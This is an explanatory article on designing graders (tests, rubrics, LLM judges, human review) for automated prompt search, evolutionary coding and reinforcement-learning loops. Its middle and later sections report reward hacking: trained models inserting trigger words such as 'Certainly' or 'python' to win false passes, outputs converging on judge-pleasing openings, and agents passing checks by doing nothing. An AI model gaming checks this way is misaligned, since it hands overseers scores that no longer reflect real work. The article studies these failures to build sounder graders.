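# Grader design for automated iteration: tests, rubrics, LLM judges and human review

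## What a grader does in an automated loop

An automated improvement loop is a cycle in which software generates candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. The candidates may be computer programs, answers to questions, instructions for a language model, or versions of the model itself. The grader is the part of the loop that turns a candidate's result into a score or verdict. It can be a few lines of code that compare two numbers, a language model that applies a list of criteria, or a person who reads the work.

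The idea comes from evolutionary computation and is older than today's large language models (LLMs). LLMs made it much more widely applicable, because they can write a plausible new candidate for almost any task that people can describe in text. But a plausible candidate may not be good, and the grader is the only part of the cycle that distinguishes better candidates from worse ones.

### One turn of the loop

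Each turn of the loop generates a candidate, runs it, grades the result, and then keeps or revises the candidate. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes such a loop for rewriting prompts, the written instructions that a language model receives. One of its test systems answers questions that need facts from more than one document. The system runs a first search, summarizes the results, and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for writing the second query is one line telling the model to produce a query from the question and the summary.

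GEPA runs the system with this prompt on a small batch of questions and records what happens. A feedback function grades the batch and returns a score and some text about the evaluation, such as a compiler's error message in a programming task. A language model reads the prompt, the record, the score and the text, and writes a new prompt. GEPA then runs the system with the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score rises, GEPA adds the new prompt to a pool and scores it on a larger validation set; if not, GEPA drops it. When GEPA reaches its limit on runs, it selects the prompt with the best validation average. In the published example, the one-line prompt has become a long page of advice, including to look for what the first search missed and not to paraphrase the original question.

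The grader does two jobs in this turn. Its score decides whether the new prompt survives, and its comments steer the next rewrite.

### Four loops and what the score changes

In the simplest loop, an agent (a language model that works through tools such as a file editor or a web browser) retries a single piece of work until it passes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one such loop in its documentation page *Define outcomes*. The user describes a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet with a financial model of a company, and supplies a rubric, a written list of criteria. A separate grader checks the spreadsheet against each criterion and reports the gaps, and the agent revises. The loop ends when the grader reports that the work satisfies the rubric or the agent runs out of iterations (three by default, twenty at most). Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, build the same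 loop around a research brief, with a grader that opens every cited web address and checks every quotation. These loops change only the document, so the agent starts the next job unchanged.

A search over prompts or agent set-ups produces something more durable. GEPA, for example, improves a prompt that then serves for every later task, while the model's weights (the numerical parameters it learned in training) stay fixed. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) extends the search from the prompt to the whole harness, the code around a model that determines what to store, retrieve and show to it. In each round, a coding agent inspects earlier harnesses and writes new ones, and the loop scores them on a set of search tasks. The loop then saves the code, scores and execution records in a folder for the next round. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

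Lee and colleagues also tested how much information the proposing agent needs besides the score. In a text-classification task, an agent with access to earlier code and scores produced harnesses with a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries written by a language model barely changed the median (34.9%), but adding the full execution records, which let the agent work out why a harness failed, raised it to 50.0%.

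Evolutionary search applies the cycle to programs that solve a problem or search for its solution. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) define such a system by its components: a task with an executable evaluator (their word for the grader), an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that alter or recombine them, and a procedure that selects which programs feed the next generation. The best-known example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, mutates some of the better programs, scores the new ones, and builds on those that score higher (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The scores don't change the language model itself, because AlphaEvolve does no training on the target problem (*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, 2026).

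In the commercial version, the service supplies the language models, the program database and the component that writes the prompts, but the customer must design the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. *AgentDiscover* (2026) has an agent run the search procedure as well, but a verifier still does the scoring.

A rising best score in such a search doesn't show what has improved. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs and list several possibilities: new algorithmic structure, retuned constants, a recombination of ideas already in the model, or a program that merely fits the evaluator. About 30% of the lines of code the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

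Reinforcement learning differs from all of these because the score changes the model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variant with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes answers, an automatic verifier gives each one a 1 or a 0, and training makes the rewarded kind of answer more likely. The grader therefore still affects the model's answers after training ends, including on tasks that nobody graded. Reinforcement learning also uses many attempts. Agrawal and colleagues gave a common reinforcement-learning algorithm 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA scored 6% higher on average across six tasks with up to 35 times fewer.

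One grader can serve more than one of these loops. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternates between two phases that share a fixed pass/fail verifier. In one phase, a small model attempts each problem eight times and trains only on the attempts that pass, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning. In the other, the model's weights stay fixed while a search picks the harness with the highest pass rate. Across question answering, mathematics and chess puzzles, alternating beat either phase alone by 7.67 to 24.38 percentage points.

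### Trials, outcomes and errors

Most of the vocabulary for graders comes from agent testing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. The transcript is the complete record of the trial, including messages, tool calls and intermediate results. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the trial. For example, an agent's statement that it has booked a flight is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A grader may examine the transcript or the outcome, and a task may have several graders.

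A good grader is both valid and reliable. Validity is how well its score tracks the quality people want from the candidate, and reliability is how consistently it scores the same candidate. A script that counts the words in an essay is perfectly reliable but has almost no validity as a measure of the essay's merit.

An unreliable grader is easy to confuse with an inconsistent agent, because both make results vary between trials. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, even if the grader never errs. To measure the grader's reliability, one has to grade the same trial twice, because the agent may perform differently in a new trial.

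When the grader gives a plain verdict, it can go wrong in two ways.

| True quality | Verdict: pass | Verdict: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Good candidate** | Correct pass | **False fail** (false negative). Rate: the share of good candidates that fail |
| **Bad candidate** | **False pass** (false positive). Rate: the share of bad candidates that pass | Correct fail |

The rows depend on somebody knowing which candidates are good. That knowledge usually comes from a more trusted and expensive grader, often a human expert.

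The denominator of each rate is the total of its own row, but some published figures use a different denominator. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker marked as wrong were right. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, whereas a false-fail rate is a share of the right answers. If the checker rejected 100 answers, 38 of them wrongly, and accepted 300 right answers, its false-fail rate is 38 out of 338, or 11%. If it accepted only 38 right answers, the rate is 50%. Cai and colleagues also state that, at a minimum, the two rates of any pass/fail grader must add up to less than one. Otherwise a good candidate is no more likely to pass than a bad one.

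False fails can be numerous and go unnoticed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs the score was 95%, although part of the gain may come from a less restrictive harness that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

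### The four families of graders

Code-based checks apply fixed rules by comparing strings, running tests, or querying a database. They are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to reject valid answers that take an unexpected form.

Model-based graders are language models prompted to assess a candidate, with or without a rubric. They can assess open-ended work that no fixed rule covers, but they cost more than code-based graders, may give different verdicts on the same work, and need calibration against human judgement.

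Human review ranges from spot checks to structured studies with trained raters. Anthropic treats expert judgement as the gold standard for quality, but such judgement is slow and expensive.

Signals from live use include error rates, complaints, and comparisons between versions given to different users. They reflect what people do with a system, but they are available only after its faults have reached users.

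Commercial tools often mix these families. OpenAI's *Graders*, for example, documents string comparison, text similarity, model graders and custom Python code, all of which return a score that can serve as the reward in fine-tuning. OpenAI plans to shut down the graders for evaluation on November 30, 2026, and, on January 6, 2027, to stop letting its remaining self-serve customers create fine-tuning jobs.

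### A worked example: the login that accepts an empty password

Anthropic uses an invented coding task to illustrate how graders combine. An agent must fix a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty. The task has five graders. A useful test of them is a bad patch that removes the flaw by refusing every login.

Two tests check that the repaired code refuses an empty password and a null value (the programmer's marker for no value at all). They give direct evidence on the reported flaw, at least for these two inputs. Neither test tries a correct password, so the bad patch passes both.

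Static analysis means examining code without running it. The task uses ruff to check for errors and poor style, mypy for inconsistent types, and bandit for known insecure patterns. These tools can flag a weakness on a line that no test executes. They can't check whether the login admits the right people, so a function that always refuses can pass all three.

The state check examines the outcome by requiring the security log to contain a blocked-login event. This confirms that the system refused a login and recorded the refusal, but not that the refusal was right, since the bad patch would also generate such events repeatedly.

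A language model also reads the patch against a code-quality rubric. It can detect problems that have no fixed pattern, such as a misleading name, a duplicated check, or a change that extends well beyond the flaw. It might also detect that nobody can log in any more, but the rubric gives it little reason to look for this, and reading a patch provides weaker evidence of its behaviour than running it.

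The remaining grader checks the agent's tool calls to confirm that it read a file in the authentication folder, edited a file, and ran the tests. Because this grader checks the method rather than the result, it would fail an agent that fixed the flaw properly with a different tool. Anthropic advises against such rigid requirements because agents regularly find valid approaches that the evaluation's designers did not anticipate. Anthropic included all five graders to show the range of options, and says that coding evaluations typically rely on unit tests and a quality rubric, with others added only as needed.

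The bad patch could therefore be accepted even if all five graders must pass it. Adding more graders of the same kind would not help, since none of them tests whether a legitimate user can still log in. One test with a valid password would expose the patch. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, guards against this problem by requiring a solution to make the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that passed before.

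### A loop improves only what its grader scores

The same gap appears in ordinary products, where it is harder to spot because the resulting behaviour looks helpful. Anthropic encountered it when building tests for web search in Claude.ai. The assistant should search when a question needs fresh information, such as the weather, and answer from its own knowledge when somebody asks who founded Apple. If the tests cover only questions that need a search, they reward searching and never penalize it, and a loop that follows them can produce an agent that searches for almost everything.

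An agent that always searches scores 100% on a set where every question calls for a search. If nine questions in ten call for one, it scores 90%, and a more discriminating agent that makes a few unnecessary searches and misses a few needed ones may well rank below it. On an evenly divided set, the agent that always searches scores 50%. OpenAI similarly recommends balancing training data or giving rare cases more weight.

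Anthropic's team wrote tests in both directions but still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests before the assistant struck a reasonable balance. The team continues to add test cases as new examples come up.

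## How grading errors change what the loop selects

The share of accepted work that is good depends on both the grader's error rates and the candidates the loop submits. The same grader can accept mostly good work on an easy task and mostly bad work on a hard one.

### The share of accepted candidates that are good

Let p be the share of candidates that are good, TPR (the true-positive rate) the share of good candidates that pass, and FPR the false-pass (or false-positive) rate. Good candidates that pass make up p·TPR of the total, and bad candidates that pass make up (1 − p)·FPR. Therefore:

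share of accepted candidates that are good = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

If 300 of 1,000 candidates are good, a grader with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10 passes 285 good candidates and 70 bad ones, so 80% of the accepted work is good. If only 50 are good, the same grader passes about 48 good candidates and 95 bad ones, and that share drops to 33%.

On the harder task, eliminating false fails would raise the share only from 33% to just under 35%, while halving the FPR would raise it to 50%. Raising it to 90% would require cutting the FPR to about 0.6%.

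Many loops retry until an attempt passes. With p at 0.05, this grader accepts about 14% of attempts, so the chance of at least one pass is 79% after ten independent attempts and 99% after thirty. But retrying doesn't make any attempt more likely to be good, so the first one to pass still has only a one-in-three chance of being good.

When tasks vary in difficulty, retries lower the share of accepted candidates that are good. Suppose p is 0.30 for half the tasks and 0.05 for the other half. After one attempt at each task, 67% of the accepted candidates are good. If the loop retries until every task has a pass, the share falls to 57%, because most of the additional passes come from the hard tasks.

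Repeated sampling looked attractive because the fraction of tasks with at least one correct answer grows predictably with the number of samples. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out that the verifiers available for coding and reasoning, such as unit tests and language-model judges, also accept some wrong answers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, summarizes their result as a limit on repeated sampling that no amount of compute can remove.

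The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the loop passes the grader's comments back to the candidate's author, the mix of good and bad candidates changes between attempts. The feedback may raise p, or it may steer bad candidates towards flaws the grader misses.

### Selection on noise

Searches over prompts and harnesses usually compare average scores on a set of tasks. The best average can be too high even if the grader marks every answer correctly.

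Suppose a loop tries twenty edits to a prompt and scores each on 50 tasks. None of the edits has any real effect, so the true pass rate stays at 60%. By chance, the scores vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 50). The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is about 73%. The loop would report a gain of 13 points from edits that do nothing, and the winning edit would be expected to score 60% on fresh tasks. With 500 tasks, the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points and the expected best score to about 64%. With forty edits and 50 tasks, the expected best score rises slightly, to 75%.

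Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The example assumes that the errors in the twenty scores are independent, which is not quite right when a loop scores all the edits on the same 50 tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every score rises and no edit gains an advantage. Only tasks on which two versions get different results can separate them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), which analyzes loops that keep whatever scores better, therefore splits the error into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each. Hu and Tang found that the measured difference between a new version and the current one had a variance per task of roughly 0.03 to 0.2. That gives a standard error of 4 to 11 points with 16 tasks and 1 to 3 points with 256.

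In their model, the best of K candidates overstates its gain on fresh tasks by an average of

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores within a round, apart from the shared error, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for sixteen). The term h² is the fraction of the variance among the scores that reflects real differences between candidates. If the edits do nothing, h² is zero and the winner's whole lead is luck. If they differ greatly in quality, h² is close to one and most of the lead is real. In Hu and Tang's data, with 16 tasks, only 1 to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the round's average survived on other tasks.

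A rule that accepts only apparent improvements adds a further bias when most edits are harmful. An edit that lowers true performance by one standard error has a 16% chance of appearing to help, and when it does, it appears to help by about half a standard error on average.

Reusing one validation set over many rounds has a similar effect, because each round gives more candidates a chance to suit those tasks by luck. Ten rounds of four edits give forty such chances. With fixed scoring rules, rescoring the winner on the same tasks gives nearly the same number, so its luck doesn't average out. The inflation doesn't simply add up across rounds, because a new candidate has to beat a score that is already too high. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It may block some harmful edits, but it may also keep a lucky version in place against a better one. Their experiments do not isolate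 its effect.

### Reported gains and real gains

Hu and Tang tested this with Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model was given some failures and wrote four new versions of the instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. They measured the real effect on a separate set of 600 tasks that the loop never used for selection. The tasks involved classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

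The main study repeated each setting eight times, with hypotheses written down before the first run. With 16 selection tasks, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The problem is most serious after the easy improvements have been made. In exploratory runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would replace. Hu and Tang therefore also started some searches from an instruction that already worked well, both in their own loop and in GEPA, the prompt optimizer from the previous section. The table gives the average gains over a few runs.

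| Search from a competent start | Selection tasks | Reported gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting loop, TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Self-rewriting loop, TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Self-rewriting loop, Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Self-rewriting loop, Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
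| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

An inflated score doesn't always mean a worse product. From a simple start, GEPA gained about 19 real points on TREC with either 16 or 256 validation tasks, although its measured gain on the 16 tasks was 38.8. Scoring a candidate on the small set takes fewer runs, so GEPA could try about ten times as many candidates on the same budget. MIPROv2, an optimizer that chooses from a fixed pool of instructions, had a larger real gain on TREC with 256 tasks (11.4 points) than with 16 (5.8). In the main study, larger sets raised real gains on TREC but not on GSM8K.

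Stricter acceptance rules did not help either. Requiring statistical significance before each replacement reduced the real gain on TREC by 7 and 12 points for the two models tested. Choosing the winner on half the tasks and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below the simple rule, with a standard error of 1.2.

A modest audit, which scored the first and current versions on 64 tasks the loop had never used, did remove the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Reliably measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks. All these experiments concern instructions and fixed scoring rules. Hu and Tang did not examine code or agents, where behaviour that varies between trials would add noise.

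### Youden's index and learning from a noisy verifier

In reinforcement learning, grading errors alter the model itself. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether these errors only slow learning or also change its outcome. They analyze group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that samples several answers to the same problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

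With a pass/fail verifier, a correct answer earns a reward with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR. The average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones is therefore J/σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the rewards and

J = TPR − FPR

is known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones. Requiring J to be above zero is the same as the minimum condition of Cai and colleagues that the false-pass and false-fail rates add up to less than one.

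Write b for the probability that the model gives a wrong answer and η for the learning rate. In its simplest form, the model of Rad and colleagues is

rate of change of b = −η · (J/σ) · b² · (1 − b)²

As long as b lies strictly between 0 and 1, every factor other than J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, nothing changes systematically. The size of J affects only the speed, so training with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as with a J of 1. If b is 1, the model never produces a correct answer, so training has nothing to reinforce, however good the verifier is.

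This condition is much easier to meet than the formula for accepted candidates suggests, so a verifier that filters finished work poorly can still be useful for training. The grader with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10 has a J of 0.85 for any p. When only 5% of answers are correct, two-thirds of the rewarded ones are wrong. But a correct answer is still more than nine times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training shifts the model towards correct answers. That raises p, which in turn raises the share of rewards that go to correct work.

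Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. They ran each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. The untrained model solved 12.8%. Training raised this to 20.8% with clean verdicts, 18.6% with a J of 0.7, and 13.4% with a J of zero. With a J of −0.1, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

The type of error also mattered. With a J of 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false fails and 14.6% when all were false passes. The runs support the prediction about direction, but the noisy ones were still behind the clean one when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether noisy training eventually catches up. In the theory, it catches up only without a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the model close to its starting point. With the penalty, final accuracy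 also depends on J.

### How much random error training tolerates

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) examined how the arrangement of errors affects training. They trained mainly Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, each with three unit tests, and scored it on 90 other problems using the true test results. In the main experiment, the training verifier sometimes inverted every test result for a whole group of attempts at a problem, with a new random draw each time the problem came up.

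With clean verdicts, the average reward late in training was 0.890, where 1 means that every test passes. Inverting up to 20% of groups changed the average by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. With 20% of groups inverted, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

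Inverting every grade in a group is a mild form of noise in GRPO. It exactly reverses each attempt's advantage, so if it happens to one group in five, four groups push the model in the right direction for each one that pushes it back. The average update keeps its direction, at 60% of its strength.

Errors that affect individual attempts or tests scramble the ranking within a group. At a 10% error rate, they lowered the best reward by 3 to 5 points in two models, while errors shared by a group lowered it by about 0.5 to 1.5 points. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, but they suggest that two verifiers with the same error rate can have different effects.

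Other studies found less tolerance for errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. One reports losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from randomly flipped verdicts. It used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, but not a common safeguard that limits the size of updates. In another, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped. That flip rate corresponds to a J of 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

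### False passes in a real test suite

Randomly flipped grades are a poor model of unit test errors. A test suite that misses a bug misses it every time, so the same wrong program receives a reward on every attempt and the error never averages out. Zhang measured the effect of such errors in a preregistered study.

Two groups of five 400-step training runs used the same model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), the same 250 MBPP tasks, the same random seeds and the same computing budget. Rewards came from the original tests in one group, about three per task, and from extra tests in the other, about 105 per task. Both groups were scored on held-out tasks with the extra tests.

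The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on held-out tasks the models trained on the stronger tests were only 0.20 points ahead. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, inside the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. The upper bound was also inside the margin for two other model families tested with the same design.

Zhang audited all 2,821 false rewards in the first model family and confirmed that about 48% went to programs with real bugs, so the false rewards weren't just quirks of the stricter tests. But the share of false rewards was at its long-run level from the first training steps, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs differed from one another. This is consistent with the tests rewarding mistakes the model already makes, rather than a common trick that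 training could reinforce.

A check that took little compute also located the weak spots before training. Zhang sampled sixteen solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The counts predicted where false rewards would later occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The study covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short runs, so its bound on harm does not extend to stronger models or longer training.

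### Errors that a candidate can learn to trigger

The theory of Youden's index applies one false-pass rate to all wrong answers. Cai and colleagues state the underlying assumption that a verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is correct. They add that real verifiers can violate this, for instance when a stock phrase makes acceptance more likely. Their correction for known error rates replaces each reward r with (r − FPR)/J, which recovers the true reward on average, but only if the assumption holds.

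Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when a verifier fails. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of several decimal numbers, where a program can always determine the true answer. They built faults into the verifier. Some were random, and others depended on a feature of the answer, such as its format, its distance from the correct value, or the presence of a particular word. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each model solved on one attempt.

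| Verifier during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes any answer within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
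| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random false passes at a rate of 50% did limited damage, but a single word that triggered false passes destroyed the model's ability, because a model can change how often it uses a word. Early in training, an honest attempt at the sum succeeds about one time in five, whereas an answer containing the word is rewarded every time. GRPO compares answers within a group, so it favours whatever behaviour comes with the word. As the word spreads, the false-pass rate climbs towards 100%. Once every answer passes, the rewards are all the same and provide no training signal.

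The behaviour that accompanies the trigger determines whether the model then stalls or collapses. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models added the word to an otherwise ordinary calculation and still got many sums right. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output.

Egashira and colleagues quantify this with conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing a pattern are, according to the true verifier. They repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. Phrases that were common at the start and tended to appear in bad answers caused collapse, while those that tended to appear in good answers caused a plateau. For example, when "reason step by" was rewarded, OLMo learned to repeat its instructions and ended with a true reward of 0.02. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in worse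 answers, but it was rarer and faded out without doing much harm.

Neither the initial error rate nor the initial value of J predicts these outcomes. If the word that triggers false passes is rare at the start, the verifier looks excellent on a sample of early answers. Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that accepted wrong values on only one side of the correct answer, which halved the accepted range. It made fewer errors at the start than the two-sided version, yet training ended worse, especially for OLMo.

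Whether a verifier's fault harms training depends on the model and on how often the fault produces a false pass. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other two models did not harm it. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the models did not exploit it.

Systematic false fails were much less dangerous, because a model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a delay. Such errors do more harm when a model cannot avoid them, as when a verifier rejects every answer in a subject.

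The faults in these experiments were artificial and the task was simple, though a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi found similar results with verifiers that nobody had deliberately broken. In one study, a language-model judge tended to accept answers with a typical opening, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten mathematics runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

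This distinction also explains much of the apparent conflict in the literature. Studies that found training robust to grading errors mostly used random flips. Zhang's false passes were systematic, but the model had no simple way to produce more of them. A third kind of error comes from wrong reference answers that match the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell steadily as these errors became more numerous, and that a correction like Cai and colleagues' failed on them even when given the true error rates.

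### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," applies both when a candidate wins by luck and when certain words raise its score regardless of quality. Overoptimization means optimizing a score so hard that it keeps rising without a matching improvement in the quality it is supposed to measure. Researchers call it reward hacking when a candidate raises its score without the intended improvement.

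Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effect in reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Using people to check every stage of the optimization would have been too expensive, so one "gold standard" reward model stood in for them and supplied the training labels for other reward models, the proxies. The researchers then optimized answers against the proxies and tracked how the proxy and gold scores diverged.

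They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers without changing the model's weights. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for both, so a loop can overoptimize without training anything. Larger models gave better answers overall and gained less from the optimization, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models, so using a larger model did not protect against overoptimization.

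Plesner and colleagues saw a similar divergence when they replaced the unit tests with language-model judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model reached a peak reward of 0.871 on the real tests, close to the 0.900 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704, after which the judge's scores kept rising while the results on the real tests fell. Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct answers, so a high rate of false fails does not explain the difference. But they trained with each judge only once, and it is unclear from the data which weakness, if any, the model was exploiting.

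Lucky winners and magic words need different remedies. Adding tasks reduces the effect of luck on a score, because good luck on one task tends to cancel bad luck on another. It doesn't help with a magic word that works on every task. For that, the loop needs a grader without the same weakness, at least some of the time. When Egashira and colleagues used the true verifier in one step out of ten, it largely rescued the runs that had stalled. Preventing the "python" collapse required the true verifier in every second step, and in most cases the models kept using the magic word alongside correct work.

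Average accuracy on a fixed sample is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe to optimize against, though it has some value. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the trained model worse, and those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, a far more accurate answer checker raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

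A grader's errors can also change as candidates get better. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Among the criteria that a weak judge newly credited in a rubric-training experiment, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and searching for bad answers that a model-based verifier accepts. They caution that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

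## Tests and other checks run by code

Checks run by code are usually reliable, but their validity depends on what their author thought to check and whether they require something not stated in the task.

### How a test suite grades a patch

SWE-bench, from which OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified, takes its tasks from real fixes to open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the pull request (a proposed change) that the project accepted to resolve it. The pull request contains the developers' fix, known as the gold patch, and the tests they wrote for it.

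OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two sets of tests that the benchmark uses to grade an agent's patch. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch (the reference fix) is applied, so they check that the agent's patch fixes the reported problem. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the gold patch is applied, so they check that the agent's patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent receives the issue and the old code but not the tests, and its patch must pass both sets.

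Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They took three agents' patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified and ran every test file in each project. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. Those tests already existed, so the check required only the extra time to run them.

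The code that reads the results can also be wrong. SWE-bench extracts the name and result of each test from a text log, using patterns written for each project. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that this parser often failed when an entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. A corrected parser changed the lists of required tests for 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and exposed 79 patches that the benchmark had wrongly passed.

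### State checks, static analysis and trusted implementations

A state check examines the outcome of a trial. Anthropic cites WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, which checks the site's database to confirm that an order exists. OSWorld, which tests control of a whole computer, inspects files, application settings and databases.

τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, compares the final state of a database with the expected one and sometimes also looks for required text in the agent's replies. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a direct test of this grader. A recorded trial that had passed scored 1 again when replayed, and scored 0 after the researchers corrupted a single write to the database.

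When the right action is to change nothing, a check of the final database state can pass an agent that did no work. In one τ-bench task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. An agent that refuses without looking anything up leaves the database in the same correct state. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. Requiring the agent's replies to include specific text doesn't always help. If that text is as short as "4", an agent can pass by sending the customer all the data.

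Static analysis, as in the login example, can flag faults that have a recognizable form, but it provides little evidence that a program computes the right result. A grader can get such evidence by running the program and a trusted implementation on the same input and looking for differences, so nobody has to work out the expected answers by hand. Wang and colleagues built a tool, PatchDiff, that uses a language model to generate tests on which an agent's patch and the gold patch behave differently. In one issue, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with automatic evaluation switched off. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. PatchDiff produced a test with a truly imaginary coordinate, which the gold patch rejected and the agent's patch accepted.

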